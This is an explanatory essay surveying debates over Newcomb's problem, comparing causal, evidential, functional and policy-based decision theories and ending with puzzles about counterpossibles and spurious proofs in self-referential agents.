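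Wherever the $100 is, the agent gets $5 more by pressing a given button with her right hand than with her left. She can't influence where the money is, so each left-handed option is causally dominated. But people who use their right hand find the $100 only one time in ten and average $15, while people who use their left hand average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent would use her left hand.

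Spencer and Wells deny that this result supports one-boxing, even though one-boxers also choose a causally dominated option and end up richer. They argue that the two groups get rich for different reasons. Everyone in the button game chooses in a room that contains $105, so the left-handers do better with the same opportunities. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,001,000, while two-boxers nearly always choose in one that contains $1,000. Spencer and Wells call this a difference in "environmental fortune", and they think it explains the one-boxers' wealth better than wise choosing does. Functional decision theorists would object to the word "fortune", since they think the agent's decision determines which room she is in.

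The button game also differs from Newcomb's problem in that the agent can't be confident about what she will do and also confident that CDT recommends it. In Newcomb's problem, she can decide to take both boxes, be confident that she will, and still think that two-boxing has the higher causal expected utility. In the button game, once she is confident that she will press white with her right hand, she should think that the $100 is probably in the black box. If she switches to black, she should think it is probably in the white one.

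Spencer and Wells make the same point about people who lack time to think. A firefighter calculates the causal expected utility of entering a burning building by each of three doors, but loses the card with the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which of them scored 10, and she has no time to redo the calculation. Spencer and Wells think she should take the middle door, although the right-hand door in fact scored 10. They would say the same if, unknown to her, the right-hand door causally dominated the others. In their view, a fact about what is best affects what an agent rationally ought to do only if she can use it.

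From this they build a new argument for two-boxing. They distinguish what an agent *objectively* ought to do, which is to choose the option with the highest actual value, from what she *rationally* ought to do. Suppose one of three closed boxes contains $9, another $10 and the third nothing, and the agent knows only which one contains the $9. She objectively ought to take the $10, but it is rational to take the $9. Usually an agent doesn't know enough to be guided by actual value. She can be guided by it, according to Spencer and Wells, when she is in a position to know that a particular option has the highest actual value, and would still be in that position on the supposition that she will choose it. They call this stable access. Their argument has two premises:

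1. An agent who has stable access to the fact that one option has the highest actual value is rationally required to choose that option.
2. In Newcomb's problem, an agent has stable access to the fact that two-boxing has the highest actual value.

She doesn't know whether two-boxing will bring her $1,000 or $1,001,000. But she knows that it will bring her $1,000 more than one-boxing would, and she still knows this when she supposes that she will two-box. The button game and the fire don't undermine this argument, because the agents in those cases have no stable access to actual value.

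A one-boxer could deny that an agent objectively ought to maximise actual value. Ahmed, who is a one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells that she ought instead to maximise, roughly, the value she would expect an option to have if she knew every fact about which her choice gives her no evidence. The contents of the opaque box aren't among those facts, so one-boxing has the higher value on this measure.

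Spencer and Wells reply with another frustrating predictor. An agent can take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B. The predictor has put $100 in whichever box he expects her not to take, or $50 in each if he expects her to take the envelope. Suppose the $100 is in box A. It seems clear that she objectively ought to take box A, even if she can't know it. On Ahmed's proposal, she objectively ought to take the envelope, because her choice is evidence about where the $100 is, so its location doesn't count.

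A functional decision theorist can instead agree that the agent should choose the option with the best actual result, but deny that two-boxing has it. Spencer and Wells work out what "would result" from one-boxing by holding the past fixed, and whether to do so is what's in dispute. They call their second premise uncontroversial, but it is uncontroversial only among people who already understand "would result" as they do.

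Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends their reading as the more natural one in English, much as Lewis did. He allows a backtracking reading too if the predictor is very reliable, but says that facts about who gets rich in the long run don't affect what an English sentence means. That is right, but a functional decision theorist could stop asserting the sentence and still make the same recommendation.

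### Who earned the million

Two-boxers still have to explain why people who choose correctly end up poorer than people who don't. One explanation depends on how to divide the credit for an agent's winnings. *Why one-box?*, a 2013 post on the forum Less Wrong, presents it in a dialogue between an imaginary one-boxer and the post's author, who was undecided and wanted help from the forum's many confident one-boxers.

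The two-boxer, as the author describes her, agrees that rationality is about winning, that winning means ending up with the most utility, and that one-boxing agents win. But she is interested in decisions, and she credits a decision only with the winnings that it causes. She puts the rest down to the agent's type, meaning the kind of agent she was when the predictor examined her. If the predictor is right about both people, the credit divides like this:

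| | Owed to her type | Owed to her decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best-off agent and the best decision are therefore in different rows. The author suggests that this is all two-boxers mean when they call Newcomb's problem unfair. The dialogue shows that a two-boxer can explain why she ends up poorer without saying anything absurd, though it doesn't prove that decisions deserve credit only for what they cause.

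The one-boxer then argues that an agent's decision algorithm has logical consequences as well as causal ones, and that ignoring the logical ones is arbitrary. The author replies that an evidential decision theorist could equally complain that two-boxers ignore the evidential consequences of their decisions. Two-boxers can reply that people make decisions to bring about good results, not to get evidence of them. They can answer the one-boxer in the same way, because working out that a good result follows from a decision is also different from bringing it about.

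This answers the charge that the restriction is arbitrary, since the two-boxer applies one principle to both cases, but it doesn't show that the principle is correct. Functional decision theorists also think that the smoker should ignore the bad news her act gives her about the gene, but they claim that a forecast of an agent's reasoning is different. To persuade them, a two-boxer would have to show that the forecast should be treated like the gene. The dialogue expresses sympathy for both sides and a worry that at this point they would only trade intuitions.

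Several readers shared Yudkowsky's complaint that two-boxers cut a decision off from its causes, and the author answered that they do so only to work out its effects. Another reader imagined a predictor who scans the agent's brain at the moment she decides, and asked why scanning it a fraction of a second earlier should make any difference. The author replied that time doesn't matter in itself. A two-boxer will take one box if her decision causally influences the scan, and both if it doesn't. The order matters only because a scan that came first can't have been influenced by the decision.

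Another reader replaced the million dollars with the life of the agent's daughter, which makes two-boxing much harder to accept. But the author pointed out that this doesn't affect the two-boxer's reasoning, since the daughter dies because of the type of agent her parent was when the predictor looked, and nobody can control that now. The reader replied that an argument with such a conclusion must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it.

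### Making oneself irrational

Causal decision theorists who separate the act from the agent's type can draw on an older idea. Parfit illustrates it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A man breaks into Parfit's house and hears him phoning the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting Parfit's children, one by one, unless Parfit opens the safe and hands over the gold within five minutes.

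It would be irrational to hand over the gold, because the robber knows that Parfit or the children could describe his car to the police, and once he has the gold he may well kill them all. It would also be irrational to ignore the threat, because he may kill one child to show that he means it. So Parfit drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room telling the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should please kill them. When the robber tries torture, Parfit says that it is agony and asks him to go on.

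Threats and torture are now useless, and the robber can only flee before the police come. He also has less reason to kill Parfit, who is in no state to write down the car's license plate number. Parfit might hurt himself or the children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, so that risk is small compared with the danger he has escaped.

Parfit concludes that on any plausible theory of rationality, it was rational for him to make himself irrational. But the things he does under the drug are still irrational. Begging a robber to shoot one's children does not become sensible because it was useful to be someone who would do so.

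Two-boxers say the same about an agent who prepares for Newcomb's problem by becoming a one-boxer. But a drugged man isn't deliberating, whereas a functional decision theorist one-boxes after thinking carefully about what she wants and how to get it. She would also say that Parfit needed the drug only because threats could sway his ordinary decisions. The story shows that a useful state can produce irrational acts, but it doesn't settle whether one-boxing is one of them.

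### The standard and the method

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, explains the separation using moral philosophy's distinction between a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, the method a person does well to follow. Similarly, the standard of success in chess is checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early in the game and valuing rooks above bishops.

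A criterion for the right choice can differ greatly from a good method of making choices. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But a person may do more good by keeping her promises and being kind to her friends than by calculating, and some people would do less good if they learned that utilitarianism was true. This doesn't count against utilitarianism as a criterion. MacAskill understands CDT and EDT as criteria too. He doesn't use CDT, EDT or FDT to make his own decisions, because no human brain could do the calculations, and he is glad to rely on rough rules.

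He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the two. When they write that followers of FDT get more utility, they usually seem to be asking which procedure is best for an agent to run. They then treat an act as rational if the best procedure outputs it. MacAskill compares this with rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. In that case FDT and CDT answer different questions, and it is odd to present them as rivals.

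MacAskill proposes that the right act, character, motive or set of rules is the one that maximises expected utility, and that the same holds for anything else we can evaluate. He calls this *global expected utility theory*, and he favours the version that measures expected utility causally. In Newcomb's problem, the right disposition to have before the prediction is to one-box, and the right act after it is to take both boxes. Both verdicts follow from the same causal standard, and they don't conflict because one is about a disposition and the other about an act.

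For this reason MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality", which suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. He would say that the act is irrational but the disposition behind it is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes two-boxing as *conditionally* rational, that is, rational given the agent's situation and ignoring any earlier failure to prepare.

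MacAskill thinks that global CDT can give everything we want from FDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, he says, defecting is the right act, but a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He adds conditions, such as that the agent will face the problem repeatedly or that other people can tell what sort of person she is. Those conditions don't hold for two copies of a program that are already in separate rooms. Global CDT favors a disposition only for its effects, and neither copy can affect the other by becoming more cooperative now, so the theory gives them no more reason to become cooperators than to cooperate.

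Schwarz suggests another way to get some of the benefits of cooperation without giving up CDT, by changing what agents care about. In his version of the twin case, each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own never does worse by staying silent, whatever her twin does. Someone too proud to pay a blackmailer is similarly protected. Schwarz would give motives like these to agents designed for a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems hardly ever come up.

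Causal decision theorists can therefore say that whether it is rational to choose a theory that leads to a worse outcome depends on what "choosing" means. If it means believing that the theory is true, the choice can be rational, because CDT can be the true account of rational acts even if the people who follow it end up poorer. If it means training oneself to follow the theory, the choice is an act with its own effects, and an agent who knows she will face a predictor should train herself to follow a different theory. CDT would fail by its own standard only if it included the claim that nobody should ever make herself irrational, which it does not.

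### Whether a separate verdict on the act has any use

Many people find this unsatisfying. If an agent should adopt a procedure that outputs one-boxing, it is hard to see what is gained by calling her one-boxing irrational. Gauthier avoids the problem by holding that it is rational to act on a beneficial disposition. According to MacIntosh, this view rests on the principles that the correct style of deliberation is the one that makes a person's life go best if she follows it, and that whatever this style requires is rational. People who keep mutually beneficial agreements, for example, get to make more of them. According to Darwall, Gauthier argues from this that people should accept a theory that requires them to keep such agreements, and then that this theory is correct.

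Parfit rejected that last step, and he also pointed out that different dispositions can be in a person's interests at different times. Before the prediction, an agent would benefit from being disposed to one-box. Once the money is in place, she would do better if she were disposed to two-box, so Gauthier needs to explain why she should still act on the earlier disposition. A functional decision theorist can answer that switching dispositions is not an option, because a predictor who forecasts her reasoning would have foreseen the switch.

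Readers of *Why one-box?* pressed the point about usefulness, and one asked the author to say what the disagreement was about without using the word "optimal". Both sides expect the same people to leave with the same amounts of money, and they agree about which program it would be best to run. The two-boxer adds that the best program makes a non-optimal decision, but this doesn't help anyone predict anything or get more money. The reader suspected that the two-boxer was using a private definition of "optimal". That definition would be useful if she could submit one program to the predictor and run another, but she can't.

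Two-boxers answer that their verdict on the act is advice for someone who has only the act left to choose. They tell an agent who is choosing an algorithm before the prediction to adopt one that one-boxes, but if she is already in front of the boxes and hasn't prepared, they tell her to take both. Another participant in the exchange, who favoured one-boxing, agreed that the dispute is about more than words, because two-boxers think that people who actually face the problem should take both boxes.

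The author illustrated the answer with a small game in which a player picks red or blue. If she picks red, she then picks a number from 1 to 4 and gets that many dollars. If she picks blue, she gets $5 and doesn't pick a number. The best number is 4 and the best colour is blue, although nobody can pick both. (The post gives the best number as 1, apparently by mistake.) The best choice at one stage can therefore rule out the best choice at another without contradiction. But an agent who has wisely become a one-boxer still faces the boxes, and two-boxers call her choice there irrational, whereas a player who picks blue has no second choice to criticise.

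The critical reader also denied that an agent can choose only for this occasion. "Just decide" is a procedure too, and a predictor who knows that an agent uses it can leave the box empty. The author agreed that anyone who two-boxes is a two-boxing type of agent, but denied that this makes the decision and the type the same thing. The type existed yesterday and caused the prediction, while the decision happens today and causes only the gain or loss of $1,000. A functional decision theorist can accept all of this but denies that an agent can make the decision without also settling what the agent's own procedure outputs.

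Schwarz gives an example in which the disagreement is practical. A blackmailer has learned a secret that would ruin his victim, and he will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The victim will never be blackmailed again, so refusing wouldn't deter other blackmailers. A functional decision theorist still refuses to pay, because people who predictably refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the blackmailer has already made his demand and the victim can't choose never to have met him. He admits he can't prove this from neutral premises, but says Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove the opposite either.

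## The case for taking one box without logical causes

Functional and causal decision theorists both think that an agent should ask what her choice makes happen, but some one-boxers start from other premises. Evidential decision theorists take one box because doing so is a sign of being rich, whatever explains the connection. Other one-boxers hold that an agent should choose a general policy, or keep a resolution, and that ordinary causes explain why people who do so end up with the million. If any of these views is right, a one-boxer doesn't need logical causation.

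### Choosing by the news

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) recommends that people consider what their decisions reveal instead of what those decisions cause. Ahmed sums up evidential decision theory (EDT) as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An act can indicate a good result because it causes that result or because it is a symptom of it, and EDT treats the two alike.

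Usually an act that helps to cause a result is also evidence for it. Ahmed gives an example where it isn't. On the eve of a battle, a medieval soldier can spend his last thirty florins on armour or on getting drunk. A predictor has told him that he will die by the end of the next day, and such predictions come true 99% of the time, whether or not the person wears armour. The armour would still protect him from blows, but buying it wouldn't be evidence that he will survive, so under EDT he should get drunk. Anyone who thinks he should buy the armour must think that causal facts matter in their own right.

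Ahmed defended EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In a review with the same title, Weirich (2015) explains that Ahmed considers EDT simpler than CDT because it doesn't rely on causal information. Causalists therefore have to show that this information leads to better decisions. Ahmed thinks that the two theories usually agree in realistic cases, and that EDT gives the better advice where they disagree. One of his examples is the bet on the past that Kment borrowed, in which a causalist raises her arm and loses $1. That bet is awkward for causalists, but Kment, who isn't an evidentialist, has a rule that handles it too.

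Another example comes from quantum physics. A source sends signals to two distant receivers. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and displays either "yes" or "no". The displays always agree when the switches are on the same setting, but only 25% of the time when the settings differ. Suppose a gambler must choose two different settings and then bet on whether the displays will agree. A correct bet on agreement pays $2, and a correct bet on disagreement pays $1. On average, betting on agreement is worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and betting on disagreement is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so an evidentialist bets on disagreement.

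A causalist who believes that neither receiver influences the other holds fixed what they would display at each setting. With three settings and only two possible displays, at least two settings must give the same display. So whatever her credences are, her probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of settings add up to at least 1. She will therefore value some bet on agreement at least as highly as every bet on disagreement. Ahmed publicly challenged causalists to play this game against him for money.

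A causalist can reply that the receivers do influence each other, as some philosophical accounts of causation allow. Ahmed answers that if she has any doubt about this, he can adjust the prizes so that her theory still permits the worse bet. His example shows that a correlation can be worth betting on even when nobody can identify a cause behind it. But a one-boxer also needs to know which correlations to trust, and in Ahmed's example physicists have already measured the relevant one.

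Causalists object that a one-boxer knows she would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Ahmed replies that causalists do something similar when they make two choices in a row. In a smaller version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

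| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes, then bet that the prediction was right | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| Take one box, then bet that the prediction was wrong | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |

CDT permits the agent to take both boxes, since the empty one makes no difference, and then requires her to bet that the reliable predictor was right. She gets $25, although another pair of choices would have given her $75 whatever the prediction was. Weirich replies that an agent directly controls each choice but only indirectly controls the sequence, so a causalist can apply the objection only to single choices. This reply is consistent, but it makes the objection less obvious than it at first seemed.

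### Where the news misleads

Ahmed answers the smoking lesion with the tickle defence and illustrates the reasoning with an everyday example. A woman wakes up with no working clock and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are often late, but many of them run because they know they are late. She doesn't know what time it is, so her running wouldn't be evidence that she is late. The defence fails for a smoker who can't tell what she wants, so an evidentialist must either accept that she should abstain or add something to the theory.

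In 2008, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius turned the argument about who gets rich against evidentialists. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox, and Mary bets on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. Under EDT, she should therefore bet on the Red Sox every time, and she loses an average of $0.70 a game. If she ignored the predictor and always bet on the Yankees, she would gain an average of $0.70 a game.

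Ahmed replies that an agent with more specific information shouldn't be guided by long-run averages. Most people who go for a medical check-up are ill that week, and most people who don't go are well. But someone who has been fainting all weekend should still go, because she already has good reason to think she is ill. This reply explains why Mary bets as she does, but it doesn't improve her results. A better reply might be that her situation is unstable. If she hears that she will lose and knows that she will back the Red Sox, she can work out that the Yankees will win, and then she will want to switch her bet.

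EDT recommends that two copies of one program cooperate. An agent who cooperates learns that her copy almost certainly does too, which is much better news than she would get by defecting. She doesn't have to decide whether they are running the same function. The argument also applies to people who merely resemble each other. Ahmed calculates that, with the payoffs from the earlier twin case, their choices need to match only slightly more often than chance, just as the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to be only slightly more accurate than chance.

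The tickle defence complicates this argument, though. Suppose two players are alike only in how much they feel like cooperating. If one has already noticed how she feels, her choice gives her no further evidence about the other player, so under EDT she should defect. EDT supports cooperating only if the players are also alike in how they get from their feelings to a choice. So an evidentialist who wants to defend both smoking and cooperating has to say that an agent can observe her desires in advance, but not the outcome of her own reasoning.

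### Choosing a policy

Now suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise left it empty. It is right 99% of the time. An evidentialist who sees the million is certain that it is there whichever choice she makes, so she takes both boxes for $1,001,000 rather than one for $1,000,000. She also takes both if the large box is empty. The predictor can foresee this, so she nearly always finds the large box empty.

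Ahmed accepts this result. He says that one-boxers do better on average among everyone who faces the transparent boxes, but that an agent who can see the million belongs to a narrower group of people who can all see it. Within that group, two-boxers get $1,000 more. In the original problem, the agent can't see whether the million is there, so the argument from averages still applies.

Updateless choice avoids Ahmed's result by evaluating a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. She picks the policy with the highest expected utility by the probabilities she held before observing anything in the problem, and then follows it. A policy with the highest expected utility by this measure is policy-optimal. Write π for a policy and S for a possible state of the boxes:

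EU-policy(π) = Σ P(S | π) × U(π and S)

With transparent boxes there are four policies:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
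| Take both | Take only the large box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The agent should therefore leave the $1,000 when she sees the million and take it when she doesn't. An evidentialist follows the third policy. On this view, her mistake is to update the probabilities on what she sees before using them to evaluate her response.

The same method improves EDT's verdicts in two other cases. Mary does better with a policy of always betting on the Yankees than with one of always betting on the Red Sox. If a homeowner's policy is to pay the termite blackmailer, she gets his letter only when she has no termites, so she pays him $1,000 whenever her house is sound. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter only when she has termites, and she pays him nothing. The chance of termites is the same either way, so she should refuse.

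One objection to using earlier probabilities is that it seems to rule out learning from experience. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. He objects that by her earlier probabilities she should choose avocado. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied that the best policy by those probabilities was to choose whichever sandwich she turned out to like. She still learns from the tasting because her policy specifies how to respond to it. Policy choice and ordinary updating can differ when the way she responds to an observation affects whether she makes it, as with the transparent boxes.

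Demski also pointed out that this standard doesn't require any account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. In a single-player game, the rules can specify every chance event, everything the player might observe, and how likely each outcome is under each policy. The best policy can then be calculated. He thinks this covers much of what he and other defenders of logical decision theories want, but acknowledges that it doesn't cover games between several players or uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

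These exceptions matter because two copies of a program look like two players. A theorist can treat them as one player using the same policy in two rooms, but then she has assumed that the copies' choices vary together, which is what functional decision theorists were trying to explain.

If the predictor uses a distant digit of π in place of a coin, the agent's uncertainty is about mathematics. The predictor says that it will ask her for $1,000 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it will give her $1,000,000, provided it predicts she would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit turns out to be odd. If she uses probabilities that gave each possibility 50%, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so she should pay. But those probabilities gave a 50% chance to the digit being even, which is mathematically impossible, so the theory needs an account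 of how to reason about impossible cases after all.

If P(S | π) is an ordinary conditional probability, the theory is a form of evidentialism, and the agent may have to abstain from smoking if a policy of smoking is evidence of the lesion. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a causal reading instead. His *policy-based causal decision theory* considers interventions on the agent's policy, rather than her act, in a graph of physical causes. Her policy influences the prediction, so she takes one box, but it doesn't influence whether she has the lesion, so she smokes.

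Barnett designed this theory to avoid the impossible suppositions in FDT. He thinks it makes no sense to suppose that a particular function returns an output it doesn't return, but that we can suppose the agent used a different function, which is false but possible. In the twin case, her twin uses whichever function she uses. If both twins got their policy from the program that someone copied, a physical cause connects that policy to both choices.

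A causal decision theorist will object that it is too late for the agent to choose the policy that the predictor examined. Barnett answers that a policy is only a collection of choices for different problems, so an agent who is free to make the choices is free to choose the policy. By choosing one box, he says, she also chooses to have been the kind of agent who takes one box. But her choice today doesn't physically cause what she was like yesterday. Barnett's theory removes the impossible mathematics, but it still needs something other than ordinary causation to connect the present choice to the earlier policy.

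### Keeping a resolution

That difficulty doesn't arise if the agent really did make up her mind beforehand. In Parfit's hitchhiker, she is dying in the desert with no money on her. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they get there. He can't force her to pay. Once in the city she would already be safe, so she would keep the money if she followed either CDT or EDT. The driver predicts this and leaves her in the desert.

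Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Everyone agrees that in the desert she should become someone who will pay, if she can. Her resolution to pay is an ordinary cause of the driver's prediction. The dispute is about whether that resolution gives her a reason to pay once she is safe.

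On Gauthier's view, it is rational to act on a disposition that is beneficial to have. Edward McClennen defended a related view, *resolute choice*, on which it is rational to carry out a good plan even when a particular step, taken alone, has become harmful. Barnett counts both as forerunners of his own theory. In the desert case, the agent would gladly strap on a device that would blow off her arm if she didn't pay. If she can make a resolution and keep it, she gets the same benefit without the device. Causal decision theorists can agree that keeping resolutions is a valuable skill and still call the payment irrational.

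Resolute choice needs an actual resolution, and people often face a problem without having made one. Barnett shows the danger of pretending otherwise with an example based on an idea of Hilary Greaves's. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered an interest last year gets $100 off, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is her credence that she registered, joining is worth:

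p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

The best plan last year was to register and then join. But if she probably didn't register, she shouldn't join now just because joining would have been part of a good plan. Barnett agrees, and he argues that a carefully stated policy theory gives the same answer. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the gym doesn't base the discount on a forecast of what she will do this year.

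One writer proposed in 2026 that people can cover most of these gaps with a single resolution, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit themselves to earlier, including in situations they haven't thought of. Decision theory would still determine which acts are rational. A separate field, which the writer calls *commitment theory*, would study what the resolution involves and when people should make their future selves act irrationally. A person who pays the driver would then be keeping her earlier resolution, and she could admit that paying is irrational. The writer says this gives the same practical recommendations as FDT, without any claim about changing the past.

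A causal decision theorist could accept much of this, since making a resolution is an act with ordinary effects. The proposal also explains how someone might pay the driver, or even give up her life in a case like MacAskill's, without thinking that the act gets her what she wants. But the writer is too quick to consider the resolution good by definition. Which commitments would have been good depends on which past self is deciding and what she knew. Few adults, for example, would want to be bound by the religious beliefs they held as children.

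The resolution also can't help an agent who first hears of commitment theory after the prediction, because resolving to take one box has no effect on what is already in the boxes. Commitment theory has the same gap as MacAskill's global CDT when two copies are already in separate rooms, since a causal decision theorist has no reason to resolve to cooperate. An evidentialist does, because her resolving is a sign that her copy is resolving too. The writer accepts that commitment theory needs a separate account of how one agent's choice bears on the choices of others like her.

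## Whether "logically causes" has a definite meaning

Functional decision theorists link an agent's choice to the choices of others like her through the function that they all compute. She can use this link only if there is a fact about what else would be different if the function returned a different output. When the agents are two copies of one program, most people feel they know what would be different. Other cases are much less clear, and critics suspect that claims about what would be different have no definite meaning there.

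### Supposing something impossible

Germany could have built a nuclear weapon in 1944, so people can sensibly ask what would have happened if it had. But if a deterministic program returns "cooperate", asking what would follow if it returned "defect" on the same input means supposing something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT requires agents to evaluate counterpossibles.

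A short proof shows what can go wrong. Imagine a theory that recommends to each agent whichever act would turn out best for her if the theory recommended it. Two people who follow this theory meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Their positions are the same, so they get the same advice and both take it. If the theory recommended defecting, both would defect. If it recommended cooperating, both would cooperate, which is better for each of them. So the theory recommends cooperating. Call this the main argument. If it is valid, someone can also reason like this:

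1. Suppose that the theory recommended defecting and not cooperating.
2. Every step of the main argument still holds, so the theory recommends cooperating.
3. So the theory both does and does not recommend cooperating.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, so both players would defect, both would cooperate, and the moon would be made of cheese.

The main argument relied on the claim that both players would defect if the theory recommended defecting. Once the argument has succeeded, that claim still follows, but so does its opposite, so the comparison behind the argument no longer favours cooperating.

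Schwarz points out that mathematicians deliberately reason this way. To prove there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and show that there would then be a larger one. If agents treat suppositions about their own function the same way, FDT gives them no usable advice. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of physics depend on mathematics, so he doubts that such a world would contain atoms, let alone anything an agent wants.

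The agent could suppose that her function returns "defect" and refuse to draw inferences from the mathematical facts that rule this out. But Schwarz doubts that her degrees of belief would then still be probabilities, because she would remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while being certain of something they refute. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to adapt a theorem that James Joyce proved for CDT, but that theorem assumes that suppositions don't make an agent's beliefs incoherent in this way.

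The agent would also have to decide which facts to ignore. Suppose her function returns one answer in Newcomb's problem and another in a blackmail case. When she imagines a different answer to the first problem, she could keep the second answer fixed or let it change too. If she lets it change, Schwarz warns, she may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

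Yudkowsky argued in defence that an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know which of her suppositions is impossible. This defence helps only if her ignorance is enough to keep her conditionals sensible, and a puzzle about two banknotes suggests that it isn't.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that makes this choice by searching for proofs. It has its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever the program takes. For a long but limited time, it looks for proofs of sentences of this form:

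If I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars.

If the program finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the program always takes the $5, even though nobody would expect such a proof to exist.

Two facts about logic explain this. In the formal language that the program uses, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. And according to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Then:

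1. Suppose that P is provable. The program will find the proof and, because 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. The program's formal system can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
6. The program finds this proof and takes the $5.

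The program's reasoning is logically valid. It takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and this is true only because it never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and point out that more computing time wouldn't correct the error. The program also started without information about what it would do, and this didn't prevent the spurious proof.

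This example is a little unfair because the program takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof. A better design would search for proofs about the value of both bills, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it found. In the simple universe, it would take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. In a universe that behaved identically but was harder to predict, the genuine proof would be longer, while the spurious one would be about the same length.

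The puzzle involves no predictor or copy, so it isn't a problem only for one-boxers. A causal decision theorist who intervenes on the act gets the right answer immediately, since setting the act to "take the $10" makes the universe pay $10. But she does this by treating the act as if it came from outside the program, whereas the program has to divide the world into an agent and everything else from the inside. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people who describe a decision problem have already made this division, and that making it is most of the difficulty.

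### Some partial repairs

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) discusses a program that looks for proofs in a different order. It starts with the best possible outcome and takes an act that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best outcome. With the two bills, it checks for a way to get $10 first, and so it takes the $10. If the program could prove that it would reject some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false supposition. It would then take the act after all. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent, and that the program reliably chooses the best act whose result it can prove.

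The method works less well when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program always returns "low", although "high" would be worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. It provably never returns "medium", so there is a proof that returning "medium" would be worth 3, and the method may recommend it. Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complicated something has to be before it makes sense to ask what it should have chosen, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. Their method also requires determining whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do.

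Another repair is to have the agent do the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that an agent that acts in line with such proofs can be led to take any act, whether it finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it. If an agent is willing to defy such proofs and its reasoning is sound, it will never find one. Its alternatives then stay open while it deliberates, but only because it has a rule for behaving perversely in a situation that should never arise.

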